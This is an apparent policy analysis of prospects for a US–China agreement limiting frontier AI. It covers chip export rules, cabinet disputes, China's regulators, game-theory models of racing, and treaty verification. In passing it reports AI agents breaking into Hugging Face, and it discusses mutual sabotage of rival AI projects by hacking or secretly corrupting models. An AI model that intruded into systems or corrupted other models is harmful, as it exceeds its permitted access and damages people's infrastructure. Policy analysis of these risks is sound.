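In Congress, the clearest demand for a limit came from Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative. In late November she reposted an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, about the danger of humanity losing control of AI. According to VOA, she wrote that Congress should put curbing the frontier laboratories first, with an urgent pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and that this could not wait until 2027. One member's post is weak evidence of what the new Democratic majorities will do, but it shows that at least one Democrat in Congress now openly supports a pause on training, the strictest limit under discussion.

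In the midterms, voters in both parties opposed unrestrained building of data centres, and KJZZ reports that critics of these sites complain of noise and environmental damage. A voter who wants no data centre next door may have no view on whether OpenAI should train a larger model. Such opposition could slow American AI development by making computing power scarcer, but without an agreement or any concession from China.

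Trump's answer to those voters was to let the companies keep building but make them pay local communities. He also announced penalties for American companies that try to build data centres abroad, saying he wanted to keep the industry in the country. If he imposes them, more of these companies' computing power will be on American soil, where a future government could more easily limit it.

KJZZ also links Trump's November announcement of guardrails to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, after which he replaced the White House's cyber director. He appears to respond to trouble that voters notice. If so, another serious incident before 2029 would do more to bring about an agreement than warnings from scientists, although it might equally lead him to tighten controls on China.

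### Chips

Washington has been more willing to restrict China's access to computing power than American companies' use of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, decides which advanced chips may go to China. Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would refuse licences for certain chips. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy by replacing the presumption with case-by-case review.

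Sales must meet several conditions set out in the Federal Register. A seller's total shipments of any listed chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. Production for China may not take factory capacity away from American customers. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

The best chip China can buy under this policy is the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip. Cabinet members have described the policy inconsistently. On 13 November Bessent said Trump had made it "very clear" that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s", according to The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026). A week later he confirmed that China could buy the H200, the H100's successor, under licence. Trump said the same day that he wanted to sell only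 "older chips" and could live with selling none, though he added that China would then make its own.

#### Rented computing

Chinese companies have also used American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres outside China. BIS had advised that a company renting out computing power was exporting nothing and needed no licence. The rule of 16 November reverses this for large amounts of computing power. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. The rule applies worldwide, and it covers chips already in place if the data centre later begins renting them to such a customer.

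The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is very few by frontier standards. At 40 per cent of their peak rate, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP, while 100,000 could do it in a month. Splitting the job among linked data centres would not avoid the threshold, because BIS counts them together. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips to run or adjust existing models, but it would need the US government's permission for a frontier training run.

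Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes two provisions that make evasion harder. The controls extend to firms that train models for Chinese companies, and suppliers must check who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to say, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and reports monthly.

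The rule may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. Congress has not passed that bill, so a company could argue in court that BIS has exceeded its powers. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

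#### The quarrel between Bessent and Lutnick

The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, although the bureau belongs to the Commerce Department. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule.

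The division had become public a few days earlier, over Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Megaspeed has said there is no evidence of this. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that on 5 November Bessent asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List, the register of foreign companies that need special licences. Its unnamed sources say that Lutnick had spent a year undoing other officials' efforts against the company because he feared escalating the trade war. The Commerce Department denies that the conversation took place. Bessent then said on television that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the trade representative had wanted Megaspeed on the list for months. Huang had resigned from Nvidia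 the day before, in a scandal connected with Megaspeed.

Trump took neither side. He told reporters that one secretary wanted friendship with China and the other wanted a "blow-up", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row*. He refused to dismiss Lutnick and defended him by saying that acting against Megaspeed sooner might have caused one. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List for more than a year. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that Democrats and Republicans in Congress have demanded records or testimony, and that Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December.

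Trump's defence of Lutnick shows that he adjusts the enforcement of chip controls to suit relations with Beijing. If he will delay a listing to protect a trade truce, he might also loosen a control in exchange for something he wants on AI. But Bessent, who would negotiate such an exchange, has pressed harder than anyone else in the cabinet for stricter controls, so Beijing would be bargaining with someone who does not want to loosen them.

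BIS released the rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and lawyers expected it to take effect on the day of the meeting. Analysts told CNA that the new curbs would test the détente, but the meeting went ahead. Bessent said on his return that "the proper chip restrictions are in place", and according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) he saw no need for more. The two governments can evidently clash over chips and discuss AI safety in the same week. That is encouraging for the dialogue but less so for a limit, because as long as Washington believes chip controls can hold China back, it has less need to offer restraint of its own.

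### China's conduct

China has guardrails on AI, contrary to Trump's claim that it has none. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates online content and data, requires companies to file and register generative AI services and makes developers of large language models undergo security assessments. The Asia Society calls this the country's main clearance mechanism for such services. The US federal government imposes nothing comparable on American developers.

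The agency, however, does not prioritize the risk of a frontier model escaping control. Its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, which ties AI regulation closely to the control of information. A model could pass a review of its political content and still help someone attack a power grid.

Version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and its misuse in cyberattacks and in nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also introduces a system for grading risks. The Asia Society considers it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks and a natural starting point for technical talks. The framework gives the two sides some shared vocabulary, which they would need to agree on a limit, but grading risks does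 not by itself require anyone to stop training or deploying AI.

China's Foreign Ministry publicly rejected a slowdown of AI development in September 2026, the same month Trump dismissed one. Liu Chong took a more open view in an article for the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security. He wants shared conditions for when training should be slowed or halted. This is much closer to a real limit than anything in the official texts, because a conditional limit on training would consist of such conditions. Think tanks of this kind can float ideas that officials are not ready to endorse, but they also publish opinions that have no effect on policy, and outsiders can rarely tell the difference. The Foreign Ministry's statement is the better guide to current policy, but Liu's article suggests that people near the security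 apparatus can at least discuss an alternative.

Beijing would also rather settle the rules through the United Nations, which it wants to have the central role. This position is part of a longer effort that includes a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, an action plan in July 2025 and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, which Xi promoted in person at the APEC summit of November 2025. The Asia Society expects this effort to shape any bilateral dialogue. The effort conflicts with Trump's hostility to "globalist" regulation, so a limit that both governments could accept would probably have to begin as a bilateral text. China could still present that text at the UN afterwards as a contribution to a wider system.

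Chinese companies' practice of publishing their models' weights would be the hardest thing to fit into an agreement. Open release wins foreign users, and American restrictions like the one in June make it more attractive, because a user who has downloaded a model cannot lose access to it. Beijing would give up that advantage if it agreed to keep the strongest models closed. It has reason to consider doing so, since criminals can use an open model against Chinese targets as easily as against American ones. So far, though, it has let its companies keep publishing. Bessent alleges that Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and concludes that American laboratories must stay ahead.

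According to The Straits Times, Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because they were trying to build their own "chip stack", which he thought was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying this, since weak demand makes the licences look harmless. But the effort has high-level support. The Asia Society describes a group on the semiconductor industry with offices at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, including one for AI. Procurement rules also affect the use of foreign AI chips in state systems.

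China's chip drive has two opposite effects on the chances of a limit. As China comes to depend less on Nvidia, it will give less in return for looser export controls, which removes one of the few things Washington could offer. But progress on Chinese chips also weakens the American hope of winning through export controls alone, which might make a negotiated limit more attractive to Washington. The second effect depends on how quickly Chinese factories catch up, and if Bessent is right about "many years", it will come too late for an agreement before 2029.

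### Whether either state could carry out a limit

The Asia Society finds that neither the US nor the Chinese government has officials with both a sufficient understanding of frontier models and the authority to give orders about them. It calls this an "expertise-authority gap". If Trump and Xi agreed to bar companies from releasing any model that fails an agreed test, each country would need the expertise to run the test and the authority to block a release.

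| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, by voluntary agreement; Energy Department laboratories for nuclear risks | Several research institutes, with no state body in charge |
| Clearing a release | no agency; companies may offer early access | Cyberspace Administration, for AI services |
| Stopping a training run | no agency with this task | no agency with this task |
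| Talking to the other side | Treasury, with trade officials | Vice premier He Lifeng, with the commerce and foreign ministries |

In the United States, most of the testing expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI voluntarily let it examine their advanced models, but it cannot block a release. In April the White House forced out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. The Energy Department has longer but narrower experience. Its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks under top-secret conditions since April 2024.

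An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs security agencies and CAISI to develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and to use the result to decide which systems count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to these models before release, but some in the industry already fear that the process will become a licensing system. If it did, Washington would have most of what it needs to enforce a limit on deployment based on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, though the test covers little else. Agencies are still competing to run the test. The White House cyber director's office made a strong bid to lead it but has since lost its director.

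The US government has less control over training. Companies, rather than the government, have stopped training runs in 2026, and Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order ended the requirement that developers report the largest runs to Washington. The United States would therefore have to restore a reporting requirement before it could enforce an agreement that capped training.

The Chinese system is probably better suited to giving orders from the top. It is hard to imagine a company refusing if Xi told it to stop training a model. Deciding when to give that order would be harder. Responsibility for AI is spread across the Cyberspace Administration, the planning agency, the ministries for industry, science, public security, state security and foreign affairs, and the armed forces, and none of them specialises in judging frontier models. The nearest Chinese counterpart to CAISI is the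 China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that does not itself test models, though several members do. One of those members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American Entity List, which would make its participation awkward.

The Chinese ministries that negotiate with foreign governments do not control the ones that manage AI, so a promise from China's delegation would need support from officials outside it. According to the Asia Society, the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical knowledge to direct the other ministries. He Lifeng, who led the September talks, has more influence as a vice premier and Politburo member, but his colleague Ding Xuexiang oversees technology policy, and Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has influence over the cyberspace regulators.

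American officials, including those from CAISI, have also not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and officials in Washington tend to see this as a request for American technology. The two sides would have to overcome that suspicion before they could agree on a passing mark for a shared test.

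The Asia Society concludes that the dialogue will need at least one to two years. It expects the talks to produce technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, but no arms control treaty. It was writing before the September talks, so two years would end around the second half of 2028, shortly before the deadline.

The argument is strong for limits that depend on testing, but other limits need much less expertise. To enforce a ban on publishing the weights of models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, officials need to know the size of the training run and whether the weights are online, but not how dangerous the model is. The two leaders could also make a political commitment first and build the institutions later, as governments have often done with new technologies. The June order on Anthropic's models shows how quickly Washington can find the authority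 to act when it wants to, even without a settled process. Weak institutions are therefore a better reason to expect a vague or badly enforced limit than to expect none.

### How much conduct can predict

Both governments' current conduct makes a limit look unlikely, but American AI policy has been too unstable to show what will happen by the end of 2028. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. The rule was never enforced, and BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The policy on chips for China went from presumed refusal to case-by-case approval in January 2026, and ten months later BIS closed the rental route. The government also imposed controls on Fable 5 and then lifted them. Trump went from talking of a "hoax" to talking of "guardrails" in about two months. A forecaster who assumed that any of these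 positions was permanent would have been wrong within two years, and sometimes within weeks.

Trump's officials could carry out most of these reversals alone, by changing a rule that they or their predecessors had made, and they could change it back. None required the United States to accept a restriction for China's benefit. So the reversals do not show that Trump will move towards a limit, and his habit of reversing himself would make Beijing doubt that he would keep to one.

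Some of this conduct may also be preparation for bargaining. A government that expects to negotiate has reason to tighten its controls first, so that it has something to give up, and to reject publicly what it might later concede in return for something. The United States issued its chip rule three days before a summit, and China's rejection of a slowdown came in the same month as Xi's visit to Washington. Either could be a firm policy or an opening position, and outside observers could not tell which.

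Actions that go against a government's own interests are more informative, because it is unlikely to take them for show. The first test for the United States comes when the accord's deadlines pass on 31 December and 31 January. If a company misses them and the administration responds with a binding rule, it will have begun to limit American developers. The clearest sign from China would be a government order requiring a leading company to keep a strong model's weights private. China would lose foreign users as a result, and the company's American competitors would notice within days.

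## Whether a limit would serve either side

On 8 September 2026, two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent said of AI development, "We can't pause," adding, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The remark does not show what the United States would do if China were willing to pause. It might race anyway because winning would be so valuable, in which case no Chinese promise could persuade it to stop. Or it might prefer that both countries hold back and race only because it expects China to, in which case a credible Chinese promise might be enough.

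### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for each possibility. In both models, each government either holds back, by keeping to a limit on frontier AI, or races. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the United States. The numbers are illustrative, and China's are the same with the roles reversed.

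| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The US races, China holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The US holds back, China races | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the United States gains by racing whatever China does. It gets a payoff of 5 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 when they could have had 3. In the stag hunt, each country does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable. Which one results depends on what each country expects the other to do.

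The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a rabbit. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) used it to show how states can fail to reach a goal they all share. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them more likely to leave, which makes it sensible for him to leave too. Bessent's remark could have had that effect in Beijing.

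The two columns differ only in the value of racing alone, which depends on how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated where one game turns into the other. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks, and each chooses a careful or an accelerated pace. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. At the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to x. Whenever either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger of accidents, misuse or war. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

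(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a stag hunt if c is larger than the left-hand side.

Suppose x is 0.3. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth a fifth of the difference between winning and coming second. If the shared danger outweighs that gain, a country does better to hold back when the other does. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent would only need to think the catastrophe more than twice as bad as losing the race. At 1 per cent, it would have to think it more than twenty times as bad. Human extinction would be bad enough in either case, so much depends on whether leaders believe the danger is real. Trump has played the danger down and said that whoever wins the AI race wins, which implies a small c and a large gap between A and B. Given those beliefs, the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma.

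Other writers think the stag hunt is the better model. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that it fits a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), provided there is a non-negligible chance that the race would start a war, produce an uncontrollable system or disrupt a country's politics. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rank the payoffs the same way in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) and conclude that cooperation is far from unrealistic once the leading nations understand the risks. But the RAND inequality shows that a risk can be well above negligible and still too small to outweigh a very large prize. Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), found that cooperation could become possible when risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and proliferation, are added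 to the model.

Greater fear does not always make cooperation easier. Jervis notes that if both sides come to see mutual racing as the worst outcome, they are playing a game of chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it will not stop. Abraham and colleagues consider this game unrealistic for AGI, but in their model the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. They acknowledge that the game would change if the risk were higher when both accelerate.

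Another assumption of the RAND model is that both countries see the risks and rewards alike. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and Abraham and colleagues cite evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the strongest model. China could then be in a stag hunt, where it would prefer to hold back if the United States did too, while the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would prefer to race whatever China did. Both would still race, because China would expect the United States to. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is some evidence against this picture of China, though the plan is Alibaba's rather than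 the government's.

Two governments that want only to be safe can still alarm each other, because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Washington may see an American lead in AI as protection, and Beijing may see it as a threat. Officials can also overlook mutual restraint. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum that covered what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It recommended building but left out the possibility that neither would. The argument that "if we don't build it, they will", which the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes, also leaves out mutual restraint when it compares racing only with being overtaken.

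### How long cheating can stay hidden

So far each government has chosen only once. In practice it can watch what the other does and return to racing if the other cheats. That threat can make restraint worthwhile even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let T be the gain in each period from cheating, R from mutual restraint and P from mutual racing. If the other side discovers the cheating after k periods and then races for good, keeping the agreement pays as long as

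δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

where δ is the weight a government gives to the next period compared with the present one. A cheat gains T − R in every period before discovery and loses R − P in every period afterwards. The longer the cheating stays hidden, the further off the loss is and the less it counts.

For example, in the table's prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If δ is 0.9 a quarter, restraint survives up to six quarters of undetected cheating, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. If the payoff from cheating is much larger, say T = 20, the right-hand side rises to 17/19, or 0.89, and restraint survives only one quarter. Disputes about whether inspectors are good enough are therefore partly about how much a country could gain before they caught it.

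The weight δ also reflects how long each side expects the agreement to last. If Beijing thinks the next American president may abandon it, future benefits count for less. At δ = 0.8 and T = 5, restraint holds even if cheating stays hidden for three quarters. At T = 20, it fails even if cheating is discovered after one quarter. Jervis suggests breaking a large deal into a series of small ones, so that neither side can gain much from a single betrayal. For AI, that could mean a three-month limit that both governments renew after checking compliance.

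The formula assumes that the victim can still punish the cheat, which may not be true if the cheat reaches AGI first. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Cooperation is easier when that chance is low, because each country expects many more rounds of ordinary benefits that it could lose by cheating. Believing that AGI is close may make leaders more afraid of an accident, and so more interested in a limit, but it also weakens the threat of punishment that would keep them to it.

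*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which each side can change its speed at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate, and whenever the best AI gets ahead of it, both sides risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Only racing is stable when the risk is low, both racing and restraint are stable when it is moderate, and racing is not stable when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if developers can hide new capabilities until deployment, because a side that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. The two players are firms, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

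*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In its model, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, because a team that learns its rival is close behind will cut corners. But the teams choose their precautions only once, and none can catch another breaking a promise. Under an agreement, information also makes cheating easier to punish. Together, the two models favour inspections that show whether a country is keeping to the limit but reveal as little as possible about how capable its AI is.

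### The effect of a lead

The United States is ahead in frontier AI, and an equal limit would keep it from extending that lead. China would also have reason to be suspicious, since the limit might keep it in second place. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that observers widely read as signaling Beijing's conditions. According to the Center for American Progress, CCTV asked Washington to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition" and to prove that any rules bound American companies equally.

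Several models suggest that a larger lead makes the leader more willing to slow down, even without an agreement. In the version of Armstrong and colleagues' model where every team knows how capable the others are, the leading team's safety level, the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster, is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Δ is the team's lead, and e measures enmity, from 0 if the team does not care who wins to 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the chance of avoiding disaster is 20 per cent. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead raises it to 40 per cent.

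When Fudenberg and Koh's firms practise restraint, the leader stops at some distance ahead of safety and waits, but a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar split between countries. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and measure the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence relative to the value of winning safely. Both countries pause if this harm is large enough and race if it is small. In between, they may need to trust each other before they pause, or the leader may pause while the follower races.

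Suppose, in Roussel and colleagues' model, that the winner takes everything and even a small lead is a good guide to who will win. If the two countries are level, each will answer a pause with a pause once the harm from losing control exceeds about 1.6. If one is far ahead, it will do so whatever the level of harm, but the follower will do so only if the harm exceeds about 4.2. A wide gap therefore makes a mutual pause harder to reach, even though Roussel and colleagues stress that both countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

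Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, so a moratorium may be closer than people assume. This argument is weaker than their mathematics because the evidence is mostly open letters, American polls and government measures, including Biden's now revoked 2023 order. None of it measures what Trump or Xi believes. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

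The design of a limit can ease or worsen the problem posed by the US lead. A freeze on all new frontier training would preserve the present gap, so it should suit Washington better than Beijing. A common ceiling on the size of training runs would restrict the United States first and let China catch up to that size, so Beijing has more reason to favor a ceiling. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. If he is right, a freeze would require China to give up a goal it believes it can reach.

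### Side payments

A country that gives up more under a limit might accept compensation, which economists call a side payment. Jervis argues that a state can gain by increasing its rival's benefits from cooperation, even if it receives none of them itself, because the rival then has more reason to cooperate. He adds that the benefits must not strengthen the rival so much that it becomes a greater threat.

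In the illustration with T = 5, if Washington gives Beijing something worth 1 in every quarter until it discovers cheating, China's T rises to 6 and its R to 4. China would then keep to the limit even if its cheating could go undetected for eight quarters, up from six. But if the payment also lowers the US payoff by 1 per quarter, American T falls to 4 and R to 2, and the United States would keep to the limit only if its cheating could go undetected for at most three quarters. If the US loses half as much, that maximum is five quarters. A good side payment is therefore worth much more to the country that receives it than the other country loses by giving it.

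Access to advanced chips meets that test, since American companies want to sell them. But it may fail Jervis's condition, because China could use the chips to train stronger models. Chips would work as compensation only if the limit reliably prevented forbidden training runs. MacCarthy and Schonander reject offering China better chips in return for restrictions on its open models. McGuire also wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks, although he favours tightening them.

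China might also want American models to help it find weaknesses in its own computer systems. Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and the consultant Paul Triolo called such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. Research on controlling AI would be easier to share. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish theirs, and suggests that the United States might want to publish some of its safety practices even if China did not reciprocate. That may be a good safety policy, but Washington cannot get much in return for something it would publish anyway. Tariff cuts are a more plausible concession, since they would not help China train a model.

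### Mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a way to deter a race without a treaty. They argue that AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage and that states already have the means, such as cyberattacks, and the motive to threaten a rival's project if it could upset the balance of power. A government that expected sabotage would have less reason to start such a project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They say they are not advocating attacks and want to stabilize a deterrent that may soon exist.

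In the worked example, the threat of sabotage would lower T, because a country that expected to lose its data centres would gain less by cheating. That threat could therefore enforce an agreement as well as substitute for one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence and cooperation could complement each other, since deterrence would provide time and cooperation would help countries use it better.

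The threat of sabotage works only under demanding conditions. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side would need to see enough of the other's AI development and be able to sabotage it. The possible attacks range from hacking and secretly corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. If both countries learned to block the milder attacks, each could threaten only physical strikes on a nuclear power, a threat that is hard to believe and dangerous to carry out. A 2025 opinion article in the South China Morning Post calls the arrangement "a profoundly uneasy balance" that could escalate into a hot war.

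An AI agent could also break into a Chinese laboratory's computers by accident, as agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and the intrusion could look like deliberate sabotage. The planned incident channel might help the two governments tell an accident from sabotage.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests that the United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled attacks, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Greater resilience could make a limit easier to accept, since Jervis finds that states cooperate more readily when they can survive being cheated. But it would also weaken mutual sabotage, which requires both sides to stay vulnerable.

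### Whether to negotiate

Game theory can show which conditions make a limit worthwhile, but not how likely one is. Nobody can observe the values that Trump and Xi attach to winning, losing or a catastrophe. Even if those values were known, a stag hunt has two stable outcomes, and the payoffs alone do not determine which one the players reach. The models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, whereas a president may care more about the next election than about the national interest. Analysts' disagreements about negotiating are often about which values to put into the models.

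The think tank R Street takes the most restrictive position. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the Beijing summit in May 2026, welcomes talks but advises the United States to sign nothing. R Street fears that China would either leave an agreement after American companies had adapted to it or stay in and secretly cheat. In its view, outsiders could not tell a laboratory that obeyed an AI treaty from one that broke it. It also worries that finance officials would produce binding commitments because these look like summit achievements. It therefore takes the possibility of a deal more seriously than some supporters of one do.

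R Street's argument about secret cheating is strong if a short period of cheating could decide the race, but much weaker if the gains build slowly and inspectors could detect it within a few quarters. The danger of one side openly leaving the agreement may be smaller than R Street suggests. A navy needs years to replace the ships it did not build, while OpenAI's pause in August 2026 lasted two weeks. American companies could resume training quickly if China left, although they might still be behind if China had prepared in secret.

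MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose negotiating a limit, but for a different reason. They think Beijing would see pressure over its open models as an attempt to hold back its industry. They want technical experts to meet regularly and exchange methods of testing models and reducing risks, with red lines or release restrictions possible only once trust has grown. Such meetings are a realistic way to spread measures that each country would take anyway, but they would not by themselves solve a stag hunt, in which neither country holds back without assurance that the other will too. They could still help by changing what both governments believe, since Abraham and colleagues expect the incentives to favour acceleration until each country knows how serious the risks are and knows that the other knows it too.

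The Center for American Progress wanted the United States to raise the pace of development directly in September. American officials would have begun with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and then asked whether China was open to ways of slowing AI development. The centre did not expect a treaty. It proposed five results:

- an emergency line for AI safety
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
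- a working group on the pace of development
- a commitment to publish research on keeping AI under control
- a joint statement by the two presidents

Only the emergency line has a counterpart in the September results, the incident channel.

The centre argues that the two countries need shared self-interest rather than trust. The Chinese Communist Party wants to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The centre thinks the party probably worries more about a rushed American model than about Chinese companies, which the party believes it can control. That gives Beijing a good reason to want restraint in the United States but a weaker reason to accept it at home. Washington would probably have to insist on Chinese restraint in return for its own.

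Before September, McGuire wrote that talks should seek safety agreements that would probably restrict China's AI development and place "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities", according to MacCarthy and Schonander. His later view that the September results may be near the most that talks can achieve is consistent with this, because a limit can be desirable but unlikely. If the obstacle is China's belief that it can catch up, more meetings will not remove it unless they change how Beijing judges the danger.

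The South China Morning Post article makes the most far-reaching proposal, that Trump and Xi sign a conditional treaty limiting AI development only if models came too close to causing a global threat. A network of AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe, and governments would enforce the rules by controlling computing power. The treaty would apply to both countries, so neither would have to fall behind by acting alone. They also would not need to agree on when dangerous AI will arrive. Liu Chong's proposal for shared conditions on training is similar.

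A treaty that limits AI only once a model reaches an agreed danger level is easier to sign because it restricts little at first, but it may be harder to keep. A model near that level might be valuable enough to make cheating very tempting, and its developer's government would have a strong reason to dispute the test result. The two sides could reduce that risk by agreeing on the tests and the consequences in advance. They would also have to set the level low enough for real systems to reach it before 2029.

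## Whether compliance could be checked

American and Chinese intelligence agencies can probably already find each other's largest AI data centres. They would find it much harder to tell what the chips inside are computing, or to rule out smaller, undeclared sites. These gaps would matter more under a low limit on training, because inspectors would have to find almost every cluster of AI chips in both countries. A high limit would let them concentrate on the largest clusters.

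### The most detailed draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has published a complete draft agreement of fifteen articles. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that the draft would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but accepts that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to do so.

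The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, on which each would have a veto. Other countries could join. A technical body would coordinate inspections and propose changes to the rules.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Post-training here means further training of a model after its first large run, and the limit also covers models that already exist. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must let the technical body review its code and data, and must get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

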